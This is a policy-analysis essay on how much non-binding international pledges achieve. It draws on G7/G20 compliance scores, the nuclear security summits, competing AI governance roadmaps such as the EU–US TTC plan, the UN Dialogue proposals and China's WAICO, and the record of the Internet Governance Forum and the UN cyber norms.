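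The evidence on deadlines is mixed. In *Comparing G7/8, G20 and BRICS Compliance*, Bracht and Nguyen (2018) found that one-year deadlines had no significant effect on compliance, though their regression had only 59 observations. Longer timetables were associated with lower compliance. G7 climate commitments with deadlines have averaged 76% compliance, and the contribution on climate in *G7 France: The Évian Summit* recommends using more deadlines.

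Links to an international organisation seem to help compliance a little. Bracht and Nguyen found higher compliance with G20 commitments that name the main organisation in their field, although only one of their two models includes this factor. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, matched six subjects with such organisations, for example labour with the International Labour Organization. Compliance on the six averaged 74%, against 71% for all subjects. The three-point difference could easily have another cause, since most of the six are core economic subjects, which the G20 has always handled best.

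Ministerial meetings are the most plausible of these influences. A minister who has to face colleagues in six months has a reason to get something done, and the officials preparing the meeting will ask what happened to the last promise. G7 compliance on climate change was also 10% higher in years when environment ministers met. But governments hold ministerial meetings on subjects they already care about, so compliance could be higher in those years even if the meetings achieved nothing.

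Self-reporting by governments looks even more promising, though there is even less evidence for it. *Explaining G20 and BRICS Compliance* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) found that G20 commitments with a way for members to account for their own progress averaged +0.64, or 82%. This was the highest average of any type it compared, but only four such commitments had been scored.

All of these studies have fewer independent cases than scores. Each commitment has the same wording for every member, so Kirton and Rapson's 5,407 scores amount to something closer to 277 separate cases for judging the effect of dates. For features of a whole summit, such as the number of documents, there are only as many cases as summits. A regression that treats every score as independent will make its results look more certain than they are.

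The models also explain very little of the variation in compliance. All the factors Rapson and Kirton included, from economic conditions to the wording of commitments, accounted for 7.3% of it in the G7 and 8.3% in the G20. In an earlier analysis, Kirton and Rapson, who run the scoring, had explained about 7% and suggested that governments' actions may be largely independent of what they promise at summits.

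### Pledging what was already planned

A government can get a perfect score by promising only what it already planned to do. Its officials negotiate summit texts for months, know what their ministries plan to do, and have a strong incentive to word the pledges to match.

Under the scoring rules, a government normally gets +1 if it had already done everything a commitment asks before the summit and does not reverse it. If the G7 promises to ratify a treaty, a member that ratified it five years ago has complied. Money in a budget announced shortly before the summit can also count if the government will probably spend much of it in the following year. The Global Governance Program does not require proof that the summit caused an action, and warns against assuming it did without tracing the decision in detail.

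Many commitments require little new action. After the G20's 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the G20 Research Group judged most of the 195 commitments to be weak and largely promises to continue what members were already doing. The G7's promise to "sustain investments" in AI adoption is similar, because a government with an existing programme could keep the promise by not cutting the programme's budget.

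In the invented AI example, suppose three of the six members with full marks already had their rules in force before the summit, and two more had already passed laws due to take effect during the year. The score would still be 81%, even though the pledge could have brought about only one of the six members' rules.

Defenders of the scores can reasonably reply that a promise to continue a policy is useful if a government might otherwise stop, because it gives ministers an argument against a finance ministry looking for savings. A joint promise may also be aimed at members that haven't yet acted. If seven members have ratified a treaty and one hasn't, the pledge can put pressure on the eighth, and it would be odd to give the other seven lower scores for acting early.

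Another reply is that scores would be close to 100% if governments promised only what they were sure to do. The United States scored 27% on the Rio commitments. Joe Biden represented it at the summit in November 2024, but Donald Trump was president for most of the following year. This shows that the scores reflect real changes in policy, but it's poor evidence that pledges influence governments. The simplest reading is that Biden promised what he planned to do, Trump had different plans, and the promise made little difference to either of them.

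The objection is therefore largely right about what the scores can prove. They show whether members acted consistently with a promise, which is useful to know. Researchers would need a different kind of study to find out whether the promise mattered.

### How to estimate what would have happened anyway

The easiest improvement would be for researchers to record each member's existing laws, draft laws and budgets on the subject in the week of the summit, then give a second score only for what changed afterwards. In the invented example, this would separate the one new rule from the five that were already in force or in preparation.

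The next step is to compare the members with similar countries that made no pledge, as in the earlier welfare register example, but using figures from before the summit as well as after it. Suppose three of the eight G7 members had an incident-reporting rule before the summit and six had one after it, a rise of 37.5 percentage points. Among 20 similar countries outside the G7, the number rose from four to nine, or by 25 points. The estimated effect of the pledge is the difference of 12.5 points, equal to one G7 member out of eight.

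This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether they did in earlier years.

Researchers who obtained summit drafts could also check how often governments carried out promises that negotiators dropped before leaders signed. If governments did so about as often as they kept the promises in the final text, that text probably added little. This comparison would still tend to overstate the summits' effect, because negotiators are likely to drop promises that some government has no intention of keeping.

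Researchers can also interview the people involved. *Regional and global impacts of the 2007 Port-of-Spain Declaration on noncommunicable diseases* examines a declaration by Caribbean leaders on illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. It combines Toronto's scoring method with documents and interviews to identify how the declaration itself influenced what regional and global organisations did later. Interviews can reveal that an official put a programme in the budget because of a summit, which a score cannot show. People who worked hard on a declaration tend to remember it as important, so their accounts need support from documents written at the time.

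### The nuclear security summits

Between 2010 and 2016, leaders of about 50 countries held four summits on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Barack Obama hosted the first and last in Washington, and South Korea and the Netherlands hosted the other two. The leaders agreed on non-binding communiqués, as G7 leaders do, but individual governments made the more useful promises.

Each country was encouraged to bring a pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift". At the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, before the next summit. Others promised to ratify a treaty, convert a research reactor to safer fuel or open a training centre. A pledge like Ukraine's can be scored without a manual, by checking whether the uranium has left the country.

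From the 2012 summit onwards, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as gift baskets. Nobody had to sign, so one reluctant government couldn't weaken the text for everyone else. The most ambitious came in 2014, when 35 countries promised to meet the aims of the International Atomic Energy Agency's security guidelines and to invite periodic peer reviews. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign. China and India joined two years later, which suggests starting without them was sensible.

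Governments brought voluntary progress reports to the later nuclear security summits, and each decided what to include. Two American nonprofits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, also tracked the pledges. They counted 67 national pledges by 30 countries at the first summit and found that governments had completed about 80% of them within two years. In 2016, the White House counted more than 260 national pledges from the first three summits and reported that nearly three-quarters had been completed.

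These rates can't be compared directly with Toronto's percentages, which count partial compliance as half. A closer comparison is the share of G7 commitments that members fully met, which was 62%. The nuclear pledges did better on that measure, but each government chose its own pledges, so the problem of governments promising what they already planned to do is at least as serious as it is for the G7.

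The amount of material removed is a better measure, because it describes a result. Obama said in 2016 that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. This was about 0.2% of the world's stock, most of which belonged to military programmes that the summits largely did not address. Weight is an incomplete measure of risk, however, because a few kilograms in a poorly guarded research reactor may be more dangerous than tonnes in a military vault.

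Some of the 3.8 tonnes would have moved without the summits. The United States had been paying to remove such material since well before 2010, and a government that had already agreed to a shipment could save the announcement for a summit. Ukraine is the strongest evidence that the summits had an effect. American officials had tried for more than ten years to get its uranium out. Ukraine made its pledge in April 2010, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. The summits were not the only reason the uranium left, since the US also provided money and a new research facility, but the Seoul meeting gave both governments a deadline.

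The organisers knew the summits would end and tried to hand the work over. In 2016 the leaders adopted action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Interpol. They also set up a contact group in which officials from about 40 countries still meet. The 2014 gift basket became an IAEA document that any member of the agency can sign up to.

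Results since then have been uneven. One of the five bodies, a partnership against nuclear terrorism co-led by the US and Russia, suspended its work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that rates countries' nuclear security, reported that conditions were getting worse in many of the countries it tracks. The end of the summits may have contributed, as may the war and the general decline in cooperation with Russia, which had already stayed away from the 2016 summit.

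The physical and legal changes have lasted better than the meetings. Countries that gave up all their highly enriched uranium would find it difficult and expensive to get it back. In 2005, governments adopted an amendment that requires countries to protect nuclear material at home as well as in international transport, but they were slow to ratify it. Leaders promised at each summit to speed this up, and the amendment took effect in May 2016, weeks after the last summit. It binds the countries that ratified it whether or not there are more summits.

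## Roadmaps for cooperation between regions

Governments and researchers have drawn up several plans for AI cooperation across regions, but nearly all of them are clearer about what should happen than about who will do it. When the nuclear security summits ended in 2016, the leaders gave the remaining work to five existing bodies. A good roadmap assigns this responsibility at the start, so that people know what to do after the ministers' meetings end.

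### The five parts of a usable roadmap

"Countries will deepen their cooperation on AI incidents" is only a hope. Someone has to add five parts before anyone can act on it. Two regulators in different regions might agree on this invented entry:

- Action: publish a common form for reporting AI incidents.
- Owner: the head of the digital unit at the first regulator.
- Date: 30 June 2028.
- Resources: two staff from each regulator, and $200,000 for translation and software.
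- Review: a year later, an outside auditor counts the reports filed on the form, and the regulators decide whether to change it or drop it.

If a roadmap doesn't say who is responsible for the form, each regulator can wait for the other to act, and if it sets no deadline, nobody can say the form is late. Staff who get no time or money for the form will work on it after their ordinary duties, and often won't get to it at all. If nobody reviews the result, a form that no company ever fills in still counts as a success.

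Drafters also have a reason to leave parts out, since G20 commitments with dates or sums of money got lower compliance scores.

The table applies the five parts to five cases. Two are full roadmaps, one from the EU and the US and one that researchers proposed for the UN Dialogue. The others are a set of proposals by the two people who led the Dialogue's work on safety, a series of workshops linking three regions, and the organisation that China proposed.

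| | Action | Owner | Date | Resources | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US roadmap (2022) | Shared terms, standards, tools and risk tracking | Three expert groups | "Short-term" or "long-term" | None named | "If needed" |
| Global AI Governance Roadmap (proposed 2026) | Six annexes | Governments, with a small secretariat and the scientific panel | Three phases over 24 months | A voluntary fund for one annex | A "light successor mechanism" |
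| Safety co-leads' proposals (2026) | Science channel, safety baseline, trust fund, sandboxes | Mostly the UN | May 2027, for the science channel only | The trust fund, with no amount | None |
| Europe–Canada–Latin America workshops | Themes for cooperation | None | None | None | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Broad aims | A secretariat in Shanghai | None announced | China hosts it and offers training | None announced |

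Only the EU and the US have carried out a substantial part of their roadmap, so it is the best evidence of what happens when a roadmap has missing parts.

### What the EU and the US delivered

Senior EU and US officials began meeting in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021, when the EU was writing a binding AI law and the US relied mostly on voluntary guidance. They looked for work that both sides could use whatever their laws required, and in December 2022 the council published the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). According to the council's one-page report on a *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap* (2023), the two sides kept "full autonomy" and the council "will not produce standards".

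Three expert groups were to share the work. In the short term, they would compare the terms in each side's documents, survey international standards, and set criteria for choosing tools. Later, they would build a public online hub of methods for measuring whether AI is trustworthy, keep a tracker of AI risks, and create common tests. It makes sense to compare terms first, because two governments need to agree on what counts as a harm before they can track AI harms together.

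The first list of terms came out on 31 May 2023, six months after the roadmap. It had 65 entries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US-EU Trade and Technology Council Joint Statement*. For the council's sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, the experts added 13 terms and amended 24. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) lists "prompt", "training data" and "deep fakes" among the additions.

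The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* describes the method. Six experts, three of them from NIST, looked for existing definitions before writing their own. For example, they based the entry on autonomy on an American defence text and the EU's draft AI Act. They then invited comments for four weeks and received 34 contributions.

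Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of "an emerging consensus". That reading is generous, because there were only 34 contributions in four weeks and people could just as well have been busy. The experts also left some terms "pending", and set aside comments on them, because legislators or other institutions had not yet fixed a definition. This was prudent, but it made the list least useful for the terms whose legal meaning was still unsettled.

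Consumer advocates had argued in *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) that officials might pre-empt lawmakers by defining terms first. If they defined "bias" too narrowly, it might not cover every kind of discrimination that EU law addresses. By contrast, Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, valued the council as a place to coordinate but thought it would have limited impact because it was non-binding.

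Jeanmaire's worry was closer to what happened. The experts took their definition of training data from the AI Act, so in that case the law shaped the list. The list and the final Act also define an "AI system" in nearly the same words, but both borrowed the wording from the OECD, so the similarity does not show that the roadmap succeeded.

### What happened when the politics changed

The long-term tasks were much less successful than the list. Neither side appears to have published the joint hub, the risk tracker or the common tests.

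Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and the council does not appear to have held another ministerial meeting. One of the roadmap's two American examples, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was a statement from Joe Biden's White House with no legal force. The other, NIST's risk management framework, remained in place, but in July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. The joint roadmap had included work on bias and on measuring AI's environmental effects, so the expert groups would have lost part of their shared subject even if they had kept meeting.

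The two sides had promised a review and an update only "if needed", so the work could stop without anyone having to explain why. Deadlines and funding would not have kept the roadmap going once a government no longer wanted it, but a fixed review might have helped a little by making officials say publicly which tasks they had dropped and whether anyone else could take them over.

The list is still available, and a regulator in any country can use it without asking Washington or Brussels. Some of the working relationships lasted too. Two of the six experts, Elham Tabassi and Andrea Renda, wrote with Tanner about the 2026 summits for an unofficial forum on AI cooperation. Governments also kept cooperating across the Atlantic, but on a different subject. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative, in June 2026.

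A forum should finish something early that people can use without it. If the experts had spent their first 16 months designing the hub, they might have left nothing people could use.

### The proposed Global AI Governance Roadmap

Camelli and de Mooij had far larger ambitions for the UN Dialogue. They proposed that governments bring scattered initiatives together in one text with six annexes, two under each of three "pillars":

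- Managing risks: a common framework for testing the most advanced models, and a declaration on the integrity of information.
- Distributing rewards: a framework for access to computing power, data and skills, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
- Aligning rules: a mechanism to help national rules work together, and a paper with options for coordinating international bodies.

There is a good case for a single package, because a small foreign ministry can't follow hundreds of initiatives. A package also lets governments bargain. If the same text covers computing power and testing, a country that mainly wants computing power may accept rules on testing, and a country that mainly wants testing may pay for computing power.

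Camelli and de Mooij also argue that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments gathered scattered efforts into one framework. These precedents are less encouraging than they sound, because governments negotiated the main agreements on all three subjects under formal mandates, which the Dialogue lacks. Governments also postponed the pandemic agreement's annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens when they adopted the agreement in May 2025, because they couldn't agree on the annex, and the proposed AI roadmap would consist mostly of annexes like this one.

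The Dialogue is a poor fit for Camelli and de Mooij's plan. They describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", yet their process ends with a "zero draft", a "negotiating text" and a final roadmap for the General Assembly. Only the consultations on common understandings leave an opening for an agreement. Governments had dropped a declaration from the Dialogue's mandate, and five months later the Center on International Cooperation was in effect asking them for one, along with five other documents.

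The calendar is another problem. The plan has three phases:

| Phase | Months | If the clock started in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping: consult, map initiatives, endorse the six annexes | 0–6 | January to July 2026 |
| Exploration: hold expert discussions, write an interim report | 6–18 | July 2026 to July 2027 |
| Synthesis: draft, negotiate and finish | 18–24 | July 2027 to January 2028 |

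Camelli and de Mooij published the plan in January 2026. If its timetable is counted from then, governments would start negotiating two months after the New York session in May 2027, the last session they have arranged. If it is counted from the Dialogue's mandate in August 2025, the New York session would fall in the final phase, but governments would have had to endorse all six annexes by February 2026, five months before they first met.

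Some of the first phase took place. The co-chairs held consultations and invited written submissions, as Camelli and de Mooij had recommended. But governments endorsed none of the annexes in Geneva, and the co-chairs organised their work around four themes of their own instead of the three pillars.

The framework on access would be the hardest to fund. It would involve financing regional computing centres, building datasets in many languages, and making AI usable where internet connections are slow, for example by text message. The Dialogue has no new budget for this, so Camelli and de Mooij suggest a voluntary trust fund. A fund big enough to meet the need estimated by the UN's advisory body would depend on a few rich governments and companies, which could stop paying in any year.

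Camelli and de Mooij are also inconsistent about how much force the text should have. They want the declaration on information to create "enforceable expectations" for online platforms, but describe the smallest acceptable version of the roadmap as frameworks "rather than binding obligations". The Dialogue could produce only non-binding frameworks.

Parts of the plan could still work. The Secretary-General could write the options paper without negotiation, and experts could assemble the guidelines for governments' own use of AI from existing texts such as HUDERIA. The co-chairs could then offer both in New York as finished documents that governments are free to use. Decent purchasing guidelines in 2027 would help a benefits agency more than six annexes still under negotiation in 2028.

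### Smaller steps from the safety co-leads

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's work on safety in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they write that they would like developers to release new AI systems only after independent tests. In the meantime, they suggest steps that they think the UN could take immediately and without regret.

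One step is to set up a formal channel from the scientific panel to the diplomats before May 2027. The panel already presents its report at each Dialogue, but diplomats can ask very little at a presentation. Through the channel, the co-chairs could ask the panel in January which definitions of an AI incident let countries compare their figures, and have a written answer by March. To stay within its mandate, the panel could describe the evidence without recommending a definition. This step needs little money, and by May anyone could check whether the channel had been set up.

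The co-leads also want a common baseline for safety, grounded in human rights law and built from existing texts. They list the OECD's principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's recommendation and technical standards. They are right that another set of principles would add little. But this step still carries some risk of regret, because someone has to decide what the baseline includes.

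If the baseline includes only what all these texts share, it will cover transparency, which every government already supports, but leave out the promise companies made in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they can't control. If it includes the strongest provision from each text, many governments will have to accept terms they didn't help write, and diplomats from the 118 countries outside the major initiatives would have good reason to object.

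The third proposal is a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, so that people from poorer countries can attend. Bringing two people from each of those 118 countries to New York would cost about $1.4 million, assuming $6,000 per person, which is cheap by the standards of AI governance. The fund would not pay for the computers or trained staff that many of those governments want.

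The most original idea is a few cross-border regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before general release. Regulators in several countries would run a trial together and publish what they learn. The model is the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which financial regulators let firms test products in more than one country.

Suppose a company has built an AI system that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Regulators in three countries agree on one test plan, and each supervises a trial in two hospitals where doctors still make every diagnosis. The system misses 3% of cases in the first two countries and 12% in the third, where the hospitals have older X-ray machines. All three regulators now know to check the equipment before they approve the system, which they would not have learned from a trial in one country.

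A joint trial like this is difficult to arrange because each regulator has to allow it under its own law, hospitals may not be able to send patients' data abroad, and someone has to be liable if the system harms a patient. But three willing governments could begin without waiting for the other 190, as groups of countries did when they made joint pledges at the nuclear summits. Ukraine already has a sandbox that uses HUDERIA and could be an early partner.

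### Workshops between Europe, Canada and Latin America

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a series of closed workshops where experts from Europe, Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean prepared for the first Dialogue. The experts agreed on the importance of human rights and saw room to collaborate on standards and data governance. They also wanted governance to cover AI's whole supply chain, including its effects on the environment. The Dialogue's co-chairs attended the session where the experts discussed their findings.

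Such workshops can be useful because they are small and private. An official can admit that a national AI strategy isn't working, which few would do in front of 163 delegations. These regions also have a common interest, since most of their governments depend on AI from American or Chinese companies and need to decide what to ask of those companies.

However, the experts went too far in arguing that countries can't effectively govern what they can't build. Most countries regulate medicines and aircraft that they can't make. A regulator needs to be able to test a product, or at least judge someone else's test, which costs far less than building an advanced model.

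The workshops produced themes, but nobody is responsible for taking them further. Their influence on the Dialogue is also hard to see. The co-chairs included human rights among their areas of convergence, but so many others had asked for this that little credit can go to the workshops. The co-chairs did not include the environmental effects of AI, a less common request. The experts could turn one theme into a roadmap by asking a Canadian and a Chilean regulator to write a joint set of questions for AI suppliers within a year.

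### China's action plan and its new organisation

China has put more political weight behind its plans than anyone else. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, its economic planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation. The plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance, according to Tanner and colleagues. The agency also released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries. The collection may give officials ideas, but a government promoting its own technology is unlikely to include projects that failed.

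Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent representatives to WAIC in Shanghai, which also produced $3 billion in intended purchases.

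WAICO's supporters defend it mainly on grounds of fairness. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, who attended the signing, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Many of the members had no part in writing the G7 or OECD texts. WAICO also has a practical advantage over the UN Dialogue because its permanent office can keep working between meetings.

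China can also offer technology. Its companies release powerful models that anyone can download and adapt, and these are much cheaper to run than the leading American ones, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The Chinese government has also outlined about 5,000 training opportunities through centres that work with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union. This is the most specific promise in the offer, and it would be easy to check if China published how many people took up the places and how many of them went on to work for a regulator or ministry.

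In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, specialists described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and suggested that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing models than through diplomacy. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" but warns Europe against dismissing it, and points to Serbia, a European country among WAICO's founders.

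Others object to what China means by good governance. Xi Jinping wants AI to remain under human control. Chatham House writes that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. A member government that copied China's rules could end up with better protection against dangerous systems, tighter censorship, or both.

Critics have been less careful in describing the membership. The specialists said that few African countries had joined, but ten of the 29 founders are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Those ten are about a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's 54 countries. Chatham House describes all the founders as countries of the Global South, a label that does not fit Russia, Belarus and Serbia well. No one disputes that the founders include "no major Western democracy",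 as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) puts it.

WAICO has grown quickly. Iran, Vietnam, Togo, Sudan and Brunei sent representatives to a signing on 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and WAICO had 38 members by mid-August. The members still had to ratify the agreement. China's legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to approve it.

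In August the members were still deciding who would lead WAICO and how to govern it, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It is therefore too early to call WAICO a failure for lacking a work programme. It would be fair to judge it a year after it opens, when it should have a budget and a list of projects with dates.

### Whether rival roadmaps help countries choose

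A government that can choose between an American and a Chinese offer is in a stronger position than one with a single offer. It can ask China for training and the US for help with its ports, and both countries have a reason to improve their terms. Kazakhstan has done something like this: it joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later.

American officials have considered discouraging this. The State Department drafted a letter warning the countries that had signed its statement on AI opportunity against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The draft did not name China or WAICO, and as of mid-August the department had not sent it. Still, *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners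 to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) treats the letter as a demand to choose between the two, and it is hard to read it any other way.

There is an argument for the American position. A country that joins every initiative may do little in any of them, and the US has reason to worry about sharing details of its chip supply chain with a close partner of China. That worry is a reason to restrict access to particular information, but banning Chinese training courses wouldn't protect the supply chain.

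The demand that governments pick a side is also premature, because in August 2026 both sides were offering promises without a timetable. Several of the specialists questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap either. Many of its members were seeking reassurance that they would keep access to the most advanced American models, after the US government held up the release of one.

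Division would do the most damage in technical standards. The specialists thought that the US and China might split on standards for AI agents. Suppose a country that belongs to both groups wants an AI agent to process customs forms, and the American and Chinese suppliers have certificates from different sets of tests. Unless someone has produced a crosswalk that matches the two sets, the customs office has to repeat the tests itself or trust a certificate it can't interpret. Unlike rich countries, most of the countries that both sides are courting can't afford to repeat the tests.

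The rivalry leaves some room for cooperation. Observers who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society thought Chinese officials would be unlikely to support proposals about AI escaping human control, but might cooperate against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Governments in both groups have reason to fear such attacks, and none would have to leave its group to adopt a common test for whether a model helps an attacker.

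The UN could also make the choice easier for small countries. Its AI Resource Hub could list Pax Silica's funding and WAICO's training places alongside the UN's own offers, with an owner, a date and a sum of money for each. A ministry could then compare the offers on one page, and its officials could ask about any missing details before signing.

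## What non-binding norms and roadmaps achieved for the internet and cyber security

The US has fought over who governs a new technology before. In 2005, at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, many governments wanted to end the US's special role in overseeing the internet's address system, but the US refused. As a compromise, they set up a forum where everyone could discuss the internet, but gave it no power to make decisions. In 2015, a separate series of UN talks produced eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Both efforts are old enough to show what people do with non-binding outputs.

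### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first met in Athens in 2006. The UN Secretary-General convenes it every year, and companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. The forum can't make rules and has no authority over the organisations that run the internet. The UN's AI Dialogue has much the same limits, except that governments there will try to reach some agreement.

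Participants do much of the IGF's written work between the annual meetings. In its best practice forums, volunteers collect experience on a practical problem and write it up. In 2015, one group wrote about internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic to each other directly instead of sending it abroad and back. Engineers who want to set one up can use the group's paper without asking permission. Policy networks do similar work on broader questions, such as how to get more people online.

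People have also copied the meeting itself. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) counts more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, in a majority of UN member states. Local organisers chose to set these up, which is good evidence of uptake. A national forum can bring together a telecoms regulator, the companies it regulates and their critics, who may be able to settle a problem that a global meeting could only describe. But the count doesn't show how many of the forums have settled anything.

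The IGF's effect on the internet itself is close to impossible to find. Internet use rose from just over 15% of the world's population in 2005 to 74% in 2025, according to the same document. Cheap smartphones and mobile networks probably explain most of that rise, and it would be unwise to credit the IGF with much of the rest.

### The complaint that it was only talk

For years, critics have complained that the IGF produces only conversation. The mandate governments gave it in 2005 allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate", but it has hardly ever done so.

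Defenders of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) say people speak freely there because nobody is negotiating. If any sentence might end up in an agreed text, they argue, diplomats would read out prepared positions and companies would send lawyers instead of engineers. This is a good argument against negotiating a text, but not against recording participants' conclusions.

In July 2010 the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) asked for a working group to recommend improvements to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) by the following year. The group missed the deadline and needed three more meetings, the last in February 2012, according to ECOSOC's *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum*. A working draft from the UN's science and technology commission, CSTD (2012), contains a proposal for the IGF to produce results without negotiating them. Organisers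 would set questions before each meeting, and rapporteurs would record the answers afterwards, including any differing views.

Christoph Steck of the telecoms company Telefónica, who represented business in the group, writes in *How should the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) be improved?* that "against all odds and criticisms" the report showed that such mixed groups can get good results. As a member of the group, he isn't the best judge of that. The IGF Secretariat (2014) sent the commission a nine-page account of how it was carrying out the recommendations. In 2017 the IGF began to publish short "messages" from its annual meeting, which are easier to use than hours of video but, like the AI co-chairs' summary, don't oblige anyone to act.

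### What the 2025 review decided

Governments created the IGF for five years, then renewed it for five more and later for ten. On 17 December 2025, in their 20-year review of the World Summit, they made it a permanent forum of the UN. They decided that its secretariat should have "appropriate staffing and resources" and asked the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund it. UN bodies should now take the IGF's results into account, and the IGF has to report every year on how it is improving.

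The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (2025) calls the decision "a significant victory". The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, has long supported the forum. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) reports that governments adopted the whole review by consensus, although several delegations had significant reservations.

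The IGF's permanence is a sign that governments find it worth keeping, though they may also keep it because a forum without power costs little and threatens nobody. Its organisers no longer have to argue for its survival each decade, whereas the AI Dialogue's supporters will have to make that case for the Dialogue in 2027.

### The NETmundial roadmap

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed the scale of American surveillance online, including of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Brazil responded by hosting NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo in April 2014, where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups attempted the kind of joint text that the IGF had avoided. They edited it together and in two days finished a set of principles and a roadmap, neither of them binding. Russia and Cuba objected to the result, and India withheld its support.

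| Item in the roadmap | What happened | Who did it | NETmundial's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the end of US oversight of the address system, if possible by September 2015 | Completed in October 2016 | The US government, ICANN and internet engineers | Small: the US had announced the plan six weeks earlier |
| Renew the IGF for more than five years at a time | Ten years from 2015, permanent from 2025 | UN General Assembly | One request among several |
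| Do more IGF work between annual meetings | Best practice forums began later in 2014 | IGF secretariat and volunteers | Plausible |
| Give the IGF stable funding | Still unsettled in December 2025 | Nobody | None visible |
| Discuss mass surveillance internationally | A new UN post for a privacy expert in 2015 | UN Human Rights Council | Small: Brazil and Germany had already led a UN resolution on privacy in 2013 |

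The first item was the most important. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, coordinates the internet's domain names, and it used to do part of this work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. In March 2014 the department announced that it would hand over its role if the internet community could agree on a suitable arrangement. By the time people met in São Paulo, this item had people responsible for it, money and a target date, which is most of what a usable roadmap needs. The organisations involved completed the handover in 2016, a year late.

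NETmundial could still have influenced the announcement, because the US knew months ahead that the meeting was coming and had a reason to offer something before its critics gathered. But Snowden's disclosures had already put pressure on the US, and could explain both the announcement and the meeting. NETmundial probably strengthened a decision that the US had already made.

By contrast, the funding item was still unresolved more than eleven years later, when governments were asking for a proposal on the same subject. Nobody in São Paulo could commit the UN's money. In 2014, ICANN, Brazil's internet steering committee and the World Economic Forum also launched a body intended as a permanent successor to NETmundial, but the Internet Society declined to join and the new body wound down in 2016.

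NETmundial's way of working lasted better. Brazil held a second NETmundial in 2024, where participants endorsed guidelines for reaching agreement in mixed groups. In the 2025 review, governments "take note of" these guidelines, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a text without endorsing it.

### Eleven norms for states

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the US, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' use of information technology. Under these norms, a state should protect its critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber operations.

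Under another norm, quoted in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a state should not conduct an operation "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages another country's infrastructure. The reference to international law is a large qualification, because governments disagree about what that law forbids in cyberspace. A government that attacks a foreign power company can therefore argue that it has broken neither the law nor the norm.

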